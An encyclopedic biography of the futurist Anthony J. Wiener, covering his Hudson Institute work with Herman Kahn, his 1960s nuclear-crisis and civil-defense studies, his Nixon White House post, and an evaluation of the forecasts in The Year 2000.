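# Anthony J. Wiener, Futurist at the Hudson Institute and Co-author of The Year 2000

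## Education, the Hudson Institute and later posts

Anthony J. Wiener (July 27, 1930 – June 19, 2012) was an American futurist. He trained as a lawyer and joined the Hudson Institute, a policy research organization north of New York City, in the year it opened. He is known mainly for *The Year 2000* (1967), a book of forecasts and speculation that he wrote there with the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. He later worked on urban policy in Richard Nixon's White House, taught technology management, helped edit a journal, and advised companies and government agencies about the future.

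A futurist practices futures studies, the organized study of how societies may develop over decades. The field was young when Wiener entered it and belonged to no particular university department. In the opening essay of *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal Daedalus, the sociologist Daniel Bell pointed to two similar efforts abroad: Bertrand de Jouvenel's Futuribles project in Paris, and a British committee on the next thirty years under Michael Young and Mark Abrams. Bell chaired the Academy's Commission on the Year 2000, for which Kahn and Wiener wrote their forecast. He thought that no reliable method of prediction existed, even for technology, and that the useful work was to lay out alternatives early enough for a society to choose among them.

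Much of that work takes the form of scenarios, which describe possible sequences of events to examine choices rather than to predict. Someone planning for a border crisis might describe how a blockade leads to a mobilization and then an ultimatum, and look for points where either government could still have turned back. Few people outside the performing arts used the word "scenario" before Kahn took it up, but by the 1970s it was central to the field.

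### Harvard and the years before 1961

Wiener was born in Newark, New Jersey, and grew up in nearby Maplewood. According to Martin's *Anthony J. Wiener, Forecaster of the Future, Is Dead at 81* (2012), the New York Times obituary, he set up a public address system at his high school and, with a friend, took a car apart and rebuilt it to see whether they could. He graduated from Harvard and then from Harvard Law School, where he became a good friend of Max Singer, later a co-founder of the Hudson Institute. That friendship probably led him to Hudson, since Singer mentions it in the same sentence as Wiener's arrival there in *Hudson Institute Mourns the Loss of Founding Member Anthony J. Wiener*.

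It is not known what Wiener did between law school and Hudson. Neither Singer nor Martin gives a graduation year or names an employer before 1961. Judging by his age, he would have finished law school in about 1955 if he went straight through, which would leave a gap of some six years. His first work at Hudson dealt with nuclear crises and civil defense, and his law degree doesn't explain where he learned the subject. Kahn came to Hudson from the RAND Corporation, the research organization in California that did much of the Air Force's strategic analysis, but neither obituary places Wiener there.

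*A Fascinating Look Back at the Democratic Women’s Club in 1968*, a post on the Washington history blog Ghosts of DC, retells a Washington Post report of March 1968 on a talk by "Dr. Anthony Wiener". The passages quoted from the newspaper use only his surname, so the "Dr." could have come from the Post's reporter, Elizabeth Shelton, or from the blogger half a century later. Martin calls him "Mr. Wiener" throughout and lists only his two Harvard degrees. The contributors' notes in Daedalus don't settle the question, since they give no degree for Wiener and use "Mr." even for eminent scientists. Apart from the "Dr." itself, nothing in these sources suggests that he had a doctorate, and the title was most likely a courtesy to a think-tank speaker.

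### Hudson from the summer of 1961

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was already famous, and alarming to many people, when he set up the institute. He had worked at RAND from 1948 to 1961 as a physicist and military analyst. The Hudson Institute's biographical page, *Herman Kahn*, traces his best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), to a study of the strategic air force that he helped direct at RAND. The book treated nuclear war and its consequences as subjects for systematic analysis. Kahn called this "thinking the unthinkable" and urged the public, not only generals, to do it.

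Hudson began as a place to carry on that kind of work outside RAND. Singer recalled that its motto was "national security and international order" and that its first home was a United Nuclear Corporation campus in Eastview, New York. Wikipedia's article *Hudson Institute* places the founding in Croton-on-Hudson. Singer's account is the better one for 1961 because he was there, but Croton was certainly the address by 1977, when it appeared on the cover of a Hudson report.

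Wiener belonged to the Hudson Institute's founding staff but was not a founder in the sense that Kahn and Singer were. Hudson's death notice, which introduces Singer's tribute, calls Wiener a "founding member" in its headline and says he helped create the modern think tank "along with" Kahn and Singer. Martin also calls him a "founding member", but *Anthony J. Wiener*, the institute's standing profile of him, describes him more narrowly as a founding member of the research staff. The Hudson Institute's home page credits the founding to Kahn. The Wikipedia article adds Singer and Oscar M. Ruebhausen but not Wiener, and Hudson Institute's *Weekend Reads* (2020) called Singer the co-founder when he died in January 2020. The best evidence is Singer's own description of Wiener as "one of the first people to join us when we started Hudson", which describes an early recruit.

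Singer counted Wiener among the very few people at the heart of the Hudson Institute in its formative years, and remembered that Wiener's office was between Kahn's and his own. The rest of Singer's tribute is the fullest first-hand description of Wiener's daily work.

Singer divided Hudson's researchers roughly into those who brought special ideas of their own and those who integrated other people's, though he allowed that everyone did some of both. He called Wiener "perhaps our top unifier", who worked with everybody and supplied balance, perspective and clarity. Kahn had a gift for making an idea sound wild or outrageous, which got it attention. Working with Kahn, Wiener tended to show how the same idea followed from facts and assumptions that the listener already accepted. Singer thought that Hudson needed both approaches, and that having Wiener made its work "more civilized and academically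 respectable".

Singer's tribute calls for some caution because he was an old friend writing within days of the death about events fifty years earlier. He was also a co-founder with an interest in how people remembered the early Hudson. But he mostly credits Wiener with making other people's ideas hold together, and a friend who wanted to inflate Wiener's standing would have credited him with ideas of his own. That makes the tribute more believable, and it also makes Wiener harder to assess. If he contributed the reasoning that connects the claims in a joint work, readers cannot pick out his part as a separate set of opinions.

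By the summer of 1967 Wiener was chairman of Hudson's Research Management Council. His entry among the Daedalus contributors gives only that post and his year of birth, while most of the others list several books. The only description of the job in Hudson's notice is that he "oversaw the Institute's research strategies". Neither the notice nor Singer describes who sat on the council, what it could decide, or when Wiener took the chair. Kahn was the institute's Director and its intellectual leader, so the council presumably did not set Hudson's direction against his wishes. It probably dealt with which studies to take on and how the separate pieces of research fitted together, which would match the description of Wiener as a unifier.

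The same qualities got Wiener the assignment that made his name. When Kahn agreed to prepare a study of the year 2000 for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Singer wrote, it was natural for him to take Wiener as partner and co-author, because Wiener was very widely read and could keep up with Kahn's thinking. Singer dated this to "about 1963", but that is too early. According to Bell's history of the Commission on the Year 2000, printed in Daedalus while the work was still going on, the social psychologist Lawrence K. Frank first proposed such a body in January 1964. The Academy's new officers took up the proposal that fall and asked Bell to chair it. A planning group met in the fall of 1965, and the first full meeting followed on October 22–24. Bell wrote that Kahn and his Hudson associates undertook their papers on trends and alternative worlds only after that meeting, so Kahn's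 agreement probably dates from late 1965. The list of participants at the October meeting includes Kahn but not Wiener, so it looks as though Kahn took on the study and then brought in Wiener.

By 1965 Kahn and Wiener had worked together for four years and had already co-edited a volume, *Crises and Arms Control*, which the Hudson Institute dates to 1962 in its list of Kahn's publications. Kahn therefore knew Wiener's work on crises and arms control when he chose him.

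Wiener also spoke for the partnership in public, giving the March 1968 talk in Washington in Kahn's place. Ghosts of DC calls Kahn his "boss", which is accurate enough, though the equal billing on the book's cover obscures it. The talk is the last dated event in these accounts that places Wiener at Hudson. Neither obituary gives the year he left or makes clear whether he resigned to go into government or took leave and came back.

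### Two years in the Nixon White House

Martin writes that Wiener next spent two years in the Nixon White House, working on urban policy. Hudson's notice adds that he was an aide to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, and connects the job with Wiener's belief in centrist, nonpartisan policy.

Moynihan was a social scientist who had directed the Joint Center for Urban Studies of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nixon brought him in to run the staff work of the Council for Urban Affairs, which he created by executive order on January 23, 1969 to bring Cabinet members together to deal with the problems of the cities. According to the editorial note to Nixon's *Statement on Signing Executive Order Establishing the Council for Urban Affairs* (1969), Moynihan, as executive secretary, announced nine subcommittees after the first meeting, each chaired by a Cabinet officer. He also announced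 a separate staff committee, under the budget director Robert Mayo, to plan the economy's return to peacetime conditions after the Vietnam War. An aide who was good at combining many people's work into one argument would have been useful to Moynihan, although no account records which of these committees, if any, Wiener served.

There is also no record of how Moynihan came to choose Wiener, but the two had an obvious connection through the Academy's commission. Moynihan took part in it, attended the same October 1965 meeting as Kahn, and published an essay on federal and local government in the issue of Daedalus that carried Kahn and Wiener's first outline of their forecast.

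The exact dates of Wiener's "two years" are uncertain. The day after the council first met, The Harvard Crimson's *Moynihan Picks 4 Harvard Men* named all six of Moynihan's assistants: Stephen Hess, Christopher DeMuth, Richard Blumenthal, John Price, Michael Monroe and Leonard Zartman. Wiener was not among them, although the student newspaper was looking for Harvard men and he had two Harvard degrees. So he either arrived later or held some other kind of appointment. Moynihan himself was Nixon's urban adviser only from January 1969 to December 1970, according to the Richard Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's catalog entry, *Daniel Patrick Moynihan Papers, White House Central Files, 1969-1970*. A late start would rule out two full years under him. Either "two years" is rounded and covers parts of 1969 and 1970, which seems more likely, or Wiener stayed on after Moynihan left. The catalog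 lists 91 boxes of Moynihan's papers, which are the obvious place to look for an exact date and for anything Wiener wrote in the job.

### Teaching, editing and consulting

The record has almost no dates after this point. Wiener became a professor of technology management, the study of how organizations choose, develop and adopt technology, at a Brooklyn engineering school that had become the Polytechnic Institute of New York University by the time he died. Martin says only that Wiener taught there "for many years". The university's engineering school reposted the opening of Martin's obituary on its site, which supports the connection but doesn't show when he taught there.

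According to Hudson's notice, Wiener was Associate Editor of the scholarly journal *Technology in Society* for three decades. Martin calls him a "longtime editor" of it, which could suggest that he ran it, but this may be newspaper shorthand for the same post. Hudson's more specific title is the better one to use. If the three decades are roughly right, he must have started by about 1982 and worked on the journal for longer than his time at the White House and his documented years at Hudson combined.

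Both obituaries also list the same three consulting clients, NASA, Shell and the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization in California. The list may well have a single origin, because Martin interviewed Hudson's president, Kenneth Weinstein, for his article, and Hudson's notice quotes that article. Neither obituary gives a year, a subject or a report title for any of the three.

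Hudson wrote a scenario study for NASA, *Long-Term Prospects for Developments in Space* (Brown and Kahn, 1977), but its title page lists only Brown and Kahn, so it is not good evidence of Wiener's consulting for the agency. He may have advised NASA at another time, or independently after leaving Hudson.

Such clients probably wanted Wiener because, as Kahn's co-author, he could offer the approach of *The Year 2000* without Kahn's taste for provocation. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Future of Business*, a journalist's account of the boom in forecasting, listed the book with the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the television series *21st Century* as popular examples of the interest in the subject.

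Wiener died of cardiac arrest at his home in Closter, New Jersey, on June 19, 2012. He was 81.

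## Studies of nuclear crises and civil defense, 1962–1965

Before he wrote about the year 2000, Wiener studied how a nuclear war might begin and how a government could protect people if one did. He and his colleagues came to think that American planners were wrong to concentrate on a massive Soviet surprise attack, because a war was much more likely to grow out of a severe crisis, with some warning and with small attacks before any large one. This mattered for civil defense, which includes wartime measures to protect the population, such as shelters and evacuation. They thought civil defense could save tens of millions of people in a war that grew out of a crisis, although it looked nearly hopeless against a surprise attack on the cities.

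### Crises and Arms Control

*Crises and Arms Control* is dated October 9, 1962, thirteen days before President Kennedy told the public about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Wiener and Kahn wrote it for the Pentagon official responsible for arms control, according to Kahn's *A Paradigm for the 1965-1975 Strategic Debate* (1963). They followed it with a summary of its recommendations in September 1963. Wiener's name comes first on both, out of alphabetical order, so he probably did more of the work.

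The study included a list of twelve features common to crises, and the political scientist James A. Robinson reproduced the list in his encyclopedia article *Crisis*. In a crisis, events reach a turning point and people feel that they must act. Their goals are under threat, their information is unusually poor, they have little time, and they have less control than usual over what happens next. Relations among the participants change and tensions rise.

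Robinson thought Wiener and Kahn shared the common bias of treating a crisis as something to avoid, whereas some writers on psychotherapy and labor bargaining saw crises as inevitable and sometimes useful. He also wanted to keep the effects of a crisis, such as tension, out of its definition, and preferred to sort crises by the origin of the event, the time leaders had to decide, and the stakes. Robinson's scheme is better for comparing cases, since Wiener and Kahn's twelve loose features would fit almost any emergency. But Wiener and Kahn were writing for an official who had to prepare for crises, and a checklist of what tends to go wrong was probably more useful to him.

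The study also dealt with why wars seldom start in calm times. Wiener and Kahn called a government "conservative" if, on balance, it prefers passive to active behavior, familiar methods to new ones, and avoiding losses to making gains. Brown, Gastil and colleagues (1965) used this idea in *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense*. They argued that in calm times these preferences and ordinary safety precautions stop an incident from turning into a war. In an intense crisis, leaders may come to think every peaceful choice is worse than fighting.

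### The argument against planning for surprise attack

*Changing Prospects* is the fullest statement of the position. William M. Brown, Raymond D. Gastil, Kahn and Wiener wrote it for the Army's Office of Civil Defense. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the title page doesn't show who contributed what.

Brown and colleagues started from détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union. Détente came with what the French writer Raymond Aron called "nuclear incredulity", the inability to believe that anyone will ever use nuclear weapons. People who felt this way thought nuclear war so immoral, destructive and unmanageable that no government would choose it. Brown and colleagues replied that even if this was true, nobody could rely on it, because a leader might have irrational aims or two smaller powers might fight.

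They next assumed that the main missile forces were becoming too hard to destroy. The United States expected that after about 1967 it would have 1,000 to 1,500 Minuteman missiles in protected silos and 500 to 700 Polaris missiles on submarines. In most war games the Soviet player did not attack them, because he would have used more missiles than he destroyed. The Soviet Union could not disarm the United States, and an American first strike could not prevent serious damage to American cities in return.

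A surprise attack on American cities would therefore be a very bad move. While the cities stand, the attacker can threaten them, and Washington has a reason to spare Soviet cities. Destroying American cities at the start would give up that bargaining power and make retaliation almost certain. The authors added thirteen observations about Soviet behavior, including caution when risks grew large. Elsewhere in the report, they thought Russia's long record of doing badly at the start of wars would make Soviet leaders wary of relying on a quick victory.

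This reading of the Soviet Union is the weakest part of the argument. The authors did not expect the Soviet Union to prepare very vigorously for intercontinental war for a decade, though they allowed that forces might become more equal in the 1970s. The Soviet Union caught up in intercontinental missiles by about 1970. That made a disarming strike by either side even less promising, which supports their case against planning for surprise attack. But it also removed much of the American advantage they relied on in their crisis scenarios.

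The authors thought that almost all American analysts would rank the ways a nuclear war could start roughly as follows, from most to least likely:

1. an accident or miscalculation during a very tense crisis
2. a deliberate American strike during such a crisis
3. a deliberate Soviet strike during such a crisis
4. an accident in normal times
5. a deliberate Soviet strike in normal times

Yet they estimated that professionals in the 1950s had given about 90 percent of their attention to a Soviet strike in normal times and about 10 percent to an accident in normal times. Kahn had made the same complaint in 1963, basing a similar ranking on informal polls that he and four other analysts had taken. He ranked a Soviet strike during a crisis as more likely than an American one. By 1965 the authors had reversed that order because the new American missiles left the Soviets so little to gain.

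The percentages are an impression, since nobody seems to have counted studies or staff, and the polls recorded the opinions of a small profession. Planners should also consider more than likelihood, since an improbable attack that could kill half the country may deserve a lot of attention. The authors accepted this up to a point. They wanted planners to keep studying surprise attack as a limiting case, but objected to making it the design case, the scenario that a protective program is chiefly built to meet. Their view of how war would start later became common. In the late 1980s the political scientist Charles Hermann suggested it as one reason for the growing academic interest in crises.

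### How a scenario changes what a planner buys

Brown and colleagues sorted their scenarios by the kind of enemy. An Alpha enemy is malevolent and competent, and in the extreme version wants only to destroy the United States. A Beta enemy will take great risks for world domination. A Gamma enemy is tough but prudent, and goes to war only when peace looks even worse.

In the Alpha-1 scenario, the Soviets pick a date, perhaps years ahead, and fire at the two or three hundred largest American cities without warning. Only the largest civil defense program could keep the more vulnerable half of the population from dying at once. Saving most of the economy would cost $50 billion to $100 billion a year. A planner using this scenario will either request an impossible budget or decide that no civil defense is worth buying.

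The Gamma scenarios start with violence in East Germany. West German volunteers cross the border to help, and their government loses control of them. The Soviets send an ultimatum and reinforcements, and NATO mobilizes. After a Soviet ground attack there is a pause and an armistice, which breaks down. By now people are leaving American and European cities on their own initiative. Soviet troops advance again, and one side uses nuclear weapons on a large scale. The steps are numbered to 20, and the last is left blank.

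In the version called Gamma-2, the United States strikes first, aiming at Soviet weapons and trying to spare cities. The authors estimated that 1 to 20 million Soviets would die and that, in the mid-1960s, the surviving Soviet missiles would still threaten 10 to 40 million Americans. The two governments would then bargain over how to end the war, and the more Americans were exposed, the more Washington might have to concede.

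A planner working from this scenario has days or weeks to act. The authors thought it would be reasonable to move most people out of the cities once the armistice failed, if not before. Any later Soviet attack would probably be "ragged", meaning small and badly aimed, because the war would already have damaged the missiles and the communications needed to control them. Plans for evacuation and simple shelters in the countryside, which do little for city people in Alpha-1, become the best use of spending. One proposal was to evacuate about a hundred medium-sized cities to places 15 to 50 miles away in under ten hours. The authors thought this might save 20 to 30 million people, many of whom could still commute to their jobs.

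All of this depends on warning and on people acting on it. The authors called "strategic warning" a treacherous term, because leaders may not recognize a signal or may think responding is too costly. They also admitted that several crises without a war could have a "cry wolf" effect.

They recommended that the government seriously consider some or all of five measures:

- A crisis mobilization base, consisting of evacuation plans, trained people and supplies for the last days or weeks before a war. Evacuees would build many of the shelters themselves.
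- A tension mobilization base, meaning designs, test shelters and experienced contractors that would allow fast construction if relations worsened. The precedent was 1950, when Congress was debating a defense budget of $14 billion to $16 billion and authorized $60 billion after North Korea invaded the South.
- A postattack recuperation base, with dispersed stocks of the parts and materials that survivors would need most to restart production.
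- Agreements with the Soviet Union to cut nuclear weapons while building up defenses, and to cooperate on civil defense. A well-defended country would have less to fear from cheating, so the agreements would need less inspection.
- Blast shelters that are stronger where people live closer together. In one typical design a one-megaton bomb would kill at most about 10,000 people by blast, wherever it fell.

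The mobilization bases follow directly from the design case and cost relatively little unless the government has to use them. The blast shelters fit that case less well, because in a Gamma war many city people would already have left. The authors defended the shelters by arguing that an attack on cities might be as likely as one on weapons, and that money protects more people when it is spent on the most crowded targets. Kahn also recommended readiness programs and tension mobilization bases in his own book *On Escalation*, so those ideas cannot be credited to Wiener in particular.

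### Objections and replies

Many critics feared that civil defense would make war more likely, because if Americans seemed ready to survive a war, the Soviets might strike first out of fear or an American president might take bigger risks. In August 1963 Wiener wrote a paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency about the domestic fight over the 1961 civil defense program. According to a summary by Brown and colleagues, he found that the opponents were a very small but prestigious group who mostly argued against deterrence itself, the practice of keeping the peace by threatening retaliation. This may explain where the opposition came from, but it doesn't show that the opponents were wrong.

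In the 1965 study, the authors responded to the fear of a Soviet first strike by arguing that American missiles would survive it, so starting a war would still be about the worst choice the Soviets had. The Soviets also would not expect a president to rely on shelters, since some attacks would kill tens of millions of Americans even with considerable civil defense.

They were less convincing about the president himself. They conceded that in a very intense crisis their programs might make leaders slightly less unwilling to use nuclear weapons, but thought that a better chance of deterring the crisis, and fewer deaths if deterrence failed, would outweigh this. They also argued that a leader who can see a limit to the losses is less likely to panic. But they did not estimate the added danger or the gain. The concession matters because they ranked a deliberate American strike as the second most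 likely way for a war to begin, and in Gamma-2 the United States launches one. Their reassurances are strongest for normal times, when they expected civil defense to make little difference anyway. The dispute was still going on when Kahn (1983), in *Arms Control Through Defense*, returned to the case for combining defenses with arms control, after President Reagan had announced his program of research on missile defense.

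Other critics doubted that civil defense could work at all. Brown and colleagues replied that a planner should ask in which circumstances a program would help, and whether those were likely enough to justify the cost, rather than ask for a guarantee. They had high confidence that with well-designed shelters, most people could survive the immediate effects of even a very large attack. They had only medium confidence that the country would recover in the long term after a moderate attack, and low confidence after a large one. They expected evacuations to go smoothly enough because hurricane evacuations had, though people fleeing a hurricane can usually expect to return within days to a working economy.

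The authors expected a severe crisis to give leaders an "intense and concentrated education" in their military choices, but some psychologists held that stress makes people fall back on a few familiar options. Wiener and Kahn had discussed the problem in 1962. In 1965 the four authors answered that leaders look for new options when the usual ones are bleak enough, and gave the American blockade in the Cuban missile crisis as a possible example. But they added in the same footnote that Kennedy's advisers might never have thought of the blockade without a fairly long and unpressured time to plan. Leaders may also learn the wrong lesson from a crisis. In a passage of *On Escalation* quoted in *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), Kahn feared that Cuba and the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin crisis had left some officials too confident of their own control.

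*On War and Violence*, a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson, complained that Kahn's abstract models in *On Escalation* left out who was fighting, where and why. That criticism only partly applies to the civil defense report, which examines a specific German crisis and discusses the Soviets at length. But where the authors had no direct evidence of what Soviet leaders would do, they often relied on generalizations about national character, such as a "Byzantine tradition" of expedient warfare.

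### What the government thought of the work

In 1968 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported on three of Hudson's eight contracts with the Office of Civil Defense. The three were worth about $600,000 and had produced 11 study reports. Civil defense officials considered seven of these less useful than expected or in need of major revision. The auditors did not judge the research themselves. They mostly blamed the Office of Civil Defense, which had described the work vaguely and skipped the progress meetings its own rules required.

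*Changing Prospects* was not among the 11. Hudson wrote it under an earlier contract, and officials told the auditors that Hudson's work under earlier contracts had been "of a very high quality". Still, some of the criticism applies to its ideas. Less than three weeks after the date on *Changing Prospects*, Hudson submitted a draft on low-budget civil defense. An official sent it back as "a rehash of old, if not tired, ideas" and found its arguments one-sided. The version that Hudson eventually published has chapters on crisis contexts, the dispersal of city people and emergency planning, much the same subjects as *Changing Prospects*.

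Another Hudson draft was meant to show the importance of preparing in peacetime to manage crisis programs. The official monitoring it wrote, "Such a goal has long been achieved." A third draft recommended survival plans with different response times as a hedge against unclear warning. The monitor called this idea very sound and long a keystone of military doctrine. In these cases the officials were objecting that the ideas were not new. By 1966, at least some of the people responsible for civil defense no longer needed persuading that crises mattered. Brown and colleagues had themselves written that the past neglect was "now widely known".

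Kahn replied that speculative research should be judged by its "batting average", and that a very high average would suggest a lack of imagination. The office's acting director pointed out that the auditors had commented on only seven of some 25 reports, and said the basic purpose of such research was to stimulate thought. Both men had an interest in defending the contracts, but the office kept using Hudson. Newitt and Singer wrote *Increasing Peacetime Utility of Civil Defense* (1971) for it three years later. The auditors named no authors for the seven criticized reports, so it is unclear whether Wiener wrote any of them, though he chaired Hudson's research council by 1967.

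### From war scenarios to alternative futures

Hudson was already applying the same method to more than the outbreak of war. Kahn's 1963 *Paradigm* has a long chapter on "alternative world futures", which are contrasting descriptions of world politics between 1965 and 1975. The staff had first written them for the Air Force, to examine problems of military command that might arise in crises. They also made a card deck of shorter versions for teaching. Kahn thanked Wiener for his suggestions, though Wiener was not one of the named contributors.

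In both the crisis and civil defense studies, the analysts described several possible futures and looked for ones that planners had neglected. They could then ask how a policy would do in each. Kahn and Wiener later used the same approach for the year 2000, describing a standard world and a group of variations. In the civil defense work, though, they could recommend a single design case because they were looking only about ten years ahead and considering two governments whose weapons they could roughly count.

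## The Year 2000: its method and its accuracy

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000 were good on world population but poor on American economic growth and the Soviet Union. They called their hundred technological forecasts almost certain, but a little under half came true. Wiener defended the project as an aid to thinking. That is a fair defense of the standard world and its variations, but not of the list of innovations.

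### From the commission to the book

At its first full meeting, in October 1965, the Commission on the Year 2000 decided it needed "baselines for the future", a stock of likely and possible developments that members could use when thinking about policy. Bell wrote in his introduction to the book that the commission then gave the job to Kahn, one of its members. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, quotes the passage in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. He also describes the book as a compilation of five years of Hudson research, which would have begun in about 1962. That may be why Singer remembered the project as starting so early.

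The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, paid to set up the commission, according to the preface to the Daedalus issue. Martin writes that the Academy helped finance the study and that Hudson sponsored it. Some of Carnegie's money may therefore have gone toward the book through the Academy, though neither account gives an amount.

Bell wanted warnings about forecasting as well as forecasts, so while the Hudson Institute worked on possible futures, he had four other contributors write about what forecasters could not know. One was Fred Charles Iklé, a social scientist who attended the October meeting. His essay on how to tell a good prediction from a bad one directly follows Kahn and Wiener's 28-page outline of their forecast in the summer 1967 issue of Daedalus.

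### Thirteen trends and nine worlds

Kahn and Wiener began with the multifold trend, a set of tendencies in Western society that they mostly traced back hundreds of years. They expected all of them to continue until at least 2000, though some might level off after that:

1. more "Sensate", or worldly, cultures
2. middle-class, bureaucratic, merit-based and democratic elites
3. growth of scientific and technical knowledge
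4. organized change, especially through research and development
5. industrialization across the world
6. rising wealth and, more recently, leisure
7. population growth
8. fewer people in farming, fishing, forestry and mining
9. urbanization, and soon very large urban regions
10. more literacy and education
11. greater power to destroy on a mass scale
12. faster change
13. the spread of all these trends to more of the world

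The word "Sensate" came from the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin, who contrasted worldly cultures with religious and heroic ones. In a Sensate culture, art is realistic, amusing or commercial. In the "Late Sensate" stage, it turns to protest, shock and sensation. Kahn and Wiener thought the West had been growing more Sensate for seven or eight centuries and might be entering the late stage. They treated the Reformation, Puritanism and Stalinism as movements against the trend. If the trend can survive movements that large, thirty-three years of evidence can hardly refute it. Martin Marty (2012), a scholar of religion, pointed out in *The Year 2000?* that the book also allowed for "a variety of strange religions", which made the forecast more realistic but even harder to test.

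At the October 1965 meeting, the oceanographer Roger Revelle had asked whether anyone had tested social or economic models by "hindcast", that is, against a past period with a known outcome. Kahn and Wiener then did something close to this. They described the world in 1900, when the West was dominant and confident and Britain and France were losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. Then they listed what happened over the next two thirty-three-year periods, including two world wars, the fall of five dynasties, the Depression, fascism, the end of the colonial empires and a Chinese atomic bomb. They concluded that forecasters in 1900 or 1933 would probably have missed most of it.

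A surprise-free projection, which continues current trends and expectations, would therefore have failed badly twice. Kahn and Wiener used one anyway because they wanted a baseline that readers could compare with other possibilities and disagree with. In a passage Muehlhauser quotes from the book, they explained that such a projection can be the most probable of a thousand possibilities and still have much less than a one in a hundred chance of being right. If its chance were one in two hundred, for example, it would still be about five times as likely as the average alternative.

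Kahn and Wiener also offered to bet small sums, at even odds, that the next third of a century would bring fewer big surprises than either of the previous two. They would probably have won, since the Soviet Union collapsed before 2000 but there was no world war and no global depression on the scale of the 1930s.

From the surprise-free projection they built the standard world, their least improbable picture of 2000. The eight canonical variations each changed its main theme:

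| Type of world | Variations |
|---|---|
| More integrated: peaceful and prosperous, with arms control and political coordination | Aimed at stability; aimed at development |
| More inward-looking: almost as peaceful and prosperous, with little coordination | Communism weakens; democratic morale weakens and communism gains some energy; Europe or Japan becomes dynamic |
| Greater disarray: troubled and violent, but without a large central war | Communism weakens; communism becomes dynamic and democratic morale weakens somewhat; Europe or Japan becomes dynamic |

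These worlds differ less than they appear to in the table. Kahn and Wiener gave the ten largest powers roughly the same economic growth in all of them. In every world they also assumed only a few minor changes to the frontiers of "old" nations, the countries that had existed more or less continuously since the First World War. They classed West Germany as an old nation and expected East Germany to become a new intermediate power, so none of the nine worlds included Germany's reunification, which happened in 1990.

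### Population, income and the Soviet Union

Kahn and Wiener forecast a world population of 6.4 billion in 2000. They noted that a simple continuation of growth at the time would give about 7.2 billion. United Nations estimates put the actual figure at about 6.1 billion, so their forecast was about 5 percent too high and the extrapolation about 18 percent too high. Their forecast was closer because they expected growth to slow in most countries. They also came close on the two largest countries, forecasting 1.3 billion people for China and 1 billion for India.

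Their forecast for the United States was much less accurate. Output per head was about $3,560 in 1965. They thought that by 2000 it could exceed $15,000 in 1965 dollars, or be under $5,000 if growth was much slower. Reaching $15,000 would have required growth of about 4.2 percent a year. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's real output series, the actual rate was about 2.2 percent, which would bring output per head to roughly $7,700.

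The $15,000 a head was the top of a range, and Kahn and Wiener's best estimate was lower. They expected total output to be close to their upper limit of nearly $4,000 billion, and their "standard world" had 320 million Americans, which gives at most about $12,500 a head. The 2000 census counted 281 million people, and total output was around $2,200 billion in 1965 dollars. That was within their range of $1,500 billion to $4,000 billion but far below their best estimate.

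Kahn and Wiener were optimistic because they thought governments had learned to keep economies stable and growing. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that "We are all Keynesians today", and said they would have been less hopeful without this progress. Growth slowed after 1973, when many governments faced high inflation and high unemployment at once. There was also a tension within the forecast, which expected people in rich countries to care less about work and achievement but put American output near the top of its plausible range. Some of their predictions about leisure, such as the 13-week vacation that Martin teased them about, probably depended on that income.

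The United States still passed Kahn and Wiener's income threshold for a "postindustrial" society, a term they took from Bell. They set the threshold at about $4,000 a head, although they thought ambitious countries would need more. They expected that in such a society most people would work in services, everyone would have a guaranteed minimum income, and business firms would no longer be the main source of innovation. By 2000 most Americans did work in services, but the country had no general income guarantee, and private firms were leading the development of computers and the internet.

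Kahn and Wiener forecast that the Soviet Union would be an "early postindustrial" country of 350 million people in 2000, but it broke up in 1991. Russian income per head in 2000 was a little under $7,000 after adjusting for local prices, according to the World Bank. That is roughly $1,600 in 1965 dollars, about the same as the $1,500 Kahn and Wiener gave for the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and most of the other former republics were poorer than Russia. Two of the eight variations included a weakening of communism as a political movement, but none included an economic collapse or the end of the Soviet state.

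Some of their other economic judgments were better. They expected South Korea and Taiwan to become mass-consumption societies when both were still poor. They thought China was unlikely to recover its old standing. Their list of surprises that the projection left out included "an economically dynamic China" growing 10 percent a year. By official Chinese figures, the economy grew at close to that rate from the late 1970s to 2000. A planner who relied only on the standard world would have missed this growth, but could have had some warning by also preparing for the surprises on the list.

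### Scoring the hundred innovations

The most widely checked part of the book is a list of one hundred innovations that Kahn and Wiener expected by 2000. The fullest study of it is by Richard Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* He had eight experts from industry and universities rate each item independently on a five-point scale:

- 1, "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
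- 2, "Okay": a good prediction that came true
- 3, "Not Yet": possible, but it has not happened
- 4, "Oops": wrong
- 5, "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This rule is fairly strict, because a single "Not Yet" disqualifies an item unless another judge gives it a "Bingo". According to Muehlhauser, about 45 percent of the items passed. The best-rated forecasts included lasers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap, effective missile defense.

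The other scores are close to this one. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, graded the hundred and found that 49 percent had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25 percent had come close. He knew Albright's result beforehand, which could have influenced him, although he had initially suspected it was too low. Martin wrote in the Times obituary that "about half" had worked out, but did not say who had judged them or how. He also mentioned 150-year life spans as a miss, but the list in Daedalus has only a "general and substantial increase" in life expectancy, so that example probably comes from elsewhere in the book.

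Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine groups and found that about 80 percent of those in computers and communication were correct. No other group did better than about 50 percent. The Bell Labs abstract of the study lists the other eight as infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defense, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle.

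The economist John Kay drew a similar lesson from the same list. He thought that anyone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. Underestimating electronics fits Albright's result, because a forecast that comes true early still counts as correct. Bell had been more cautious than Kahn and Wiener, writing in the same issue of Daedalus that, in its gadgets, the America of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different from it.

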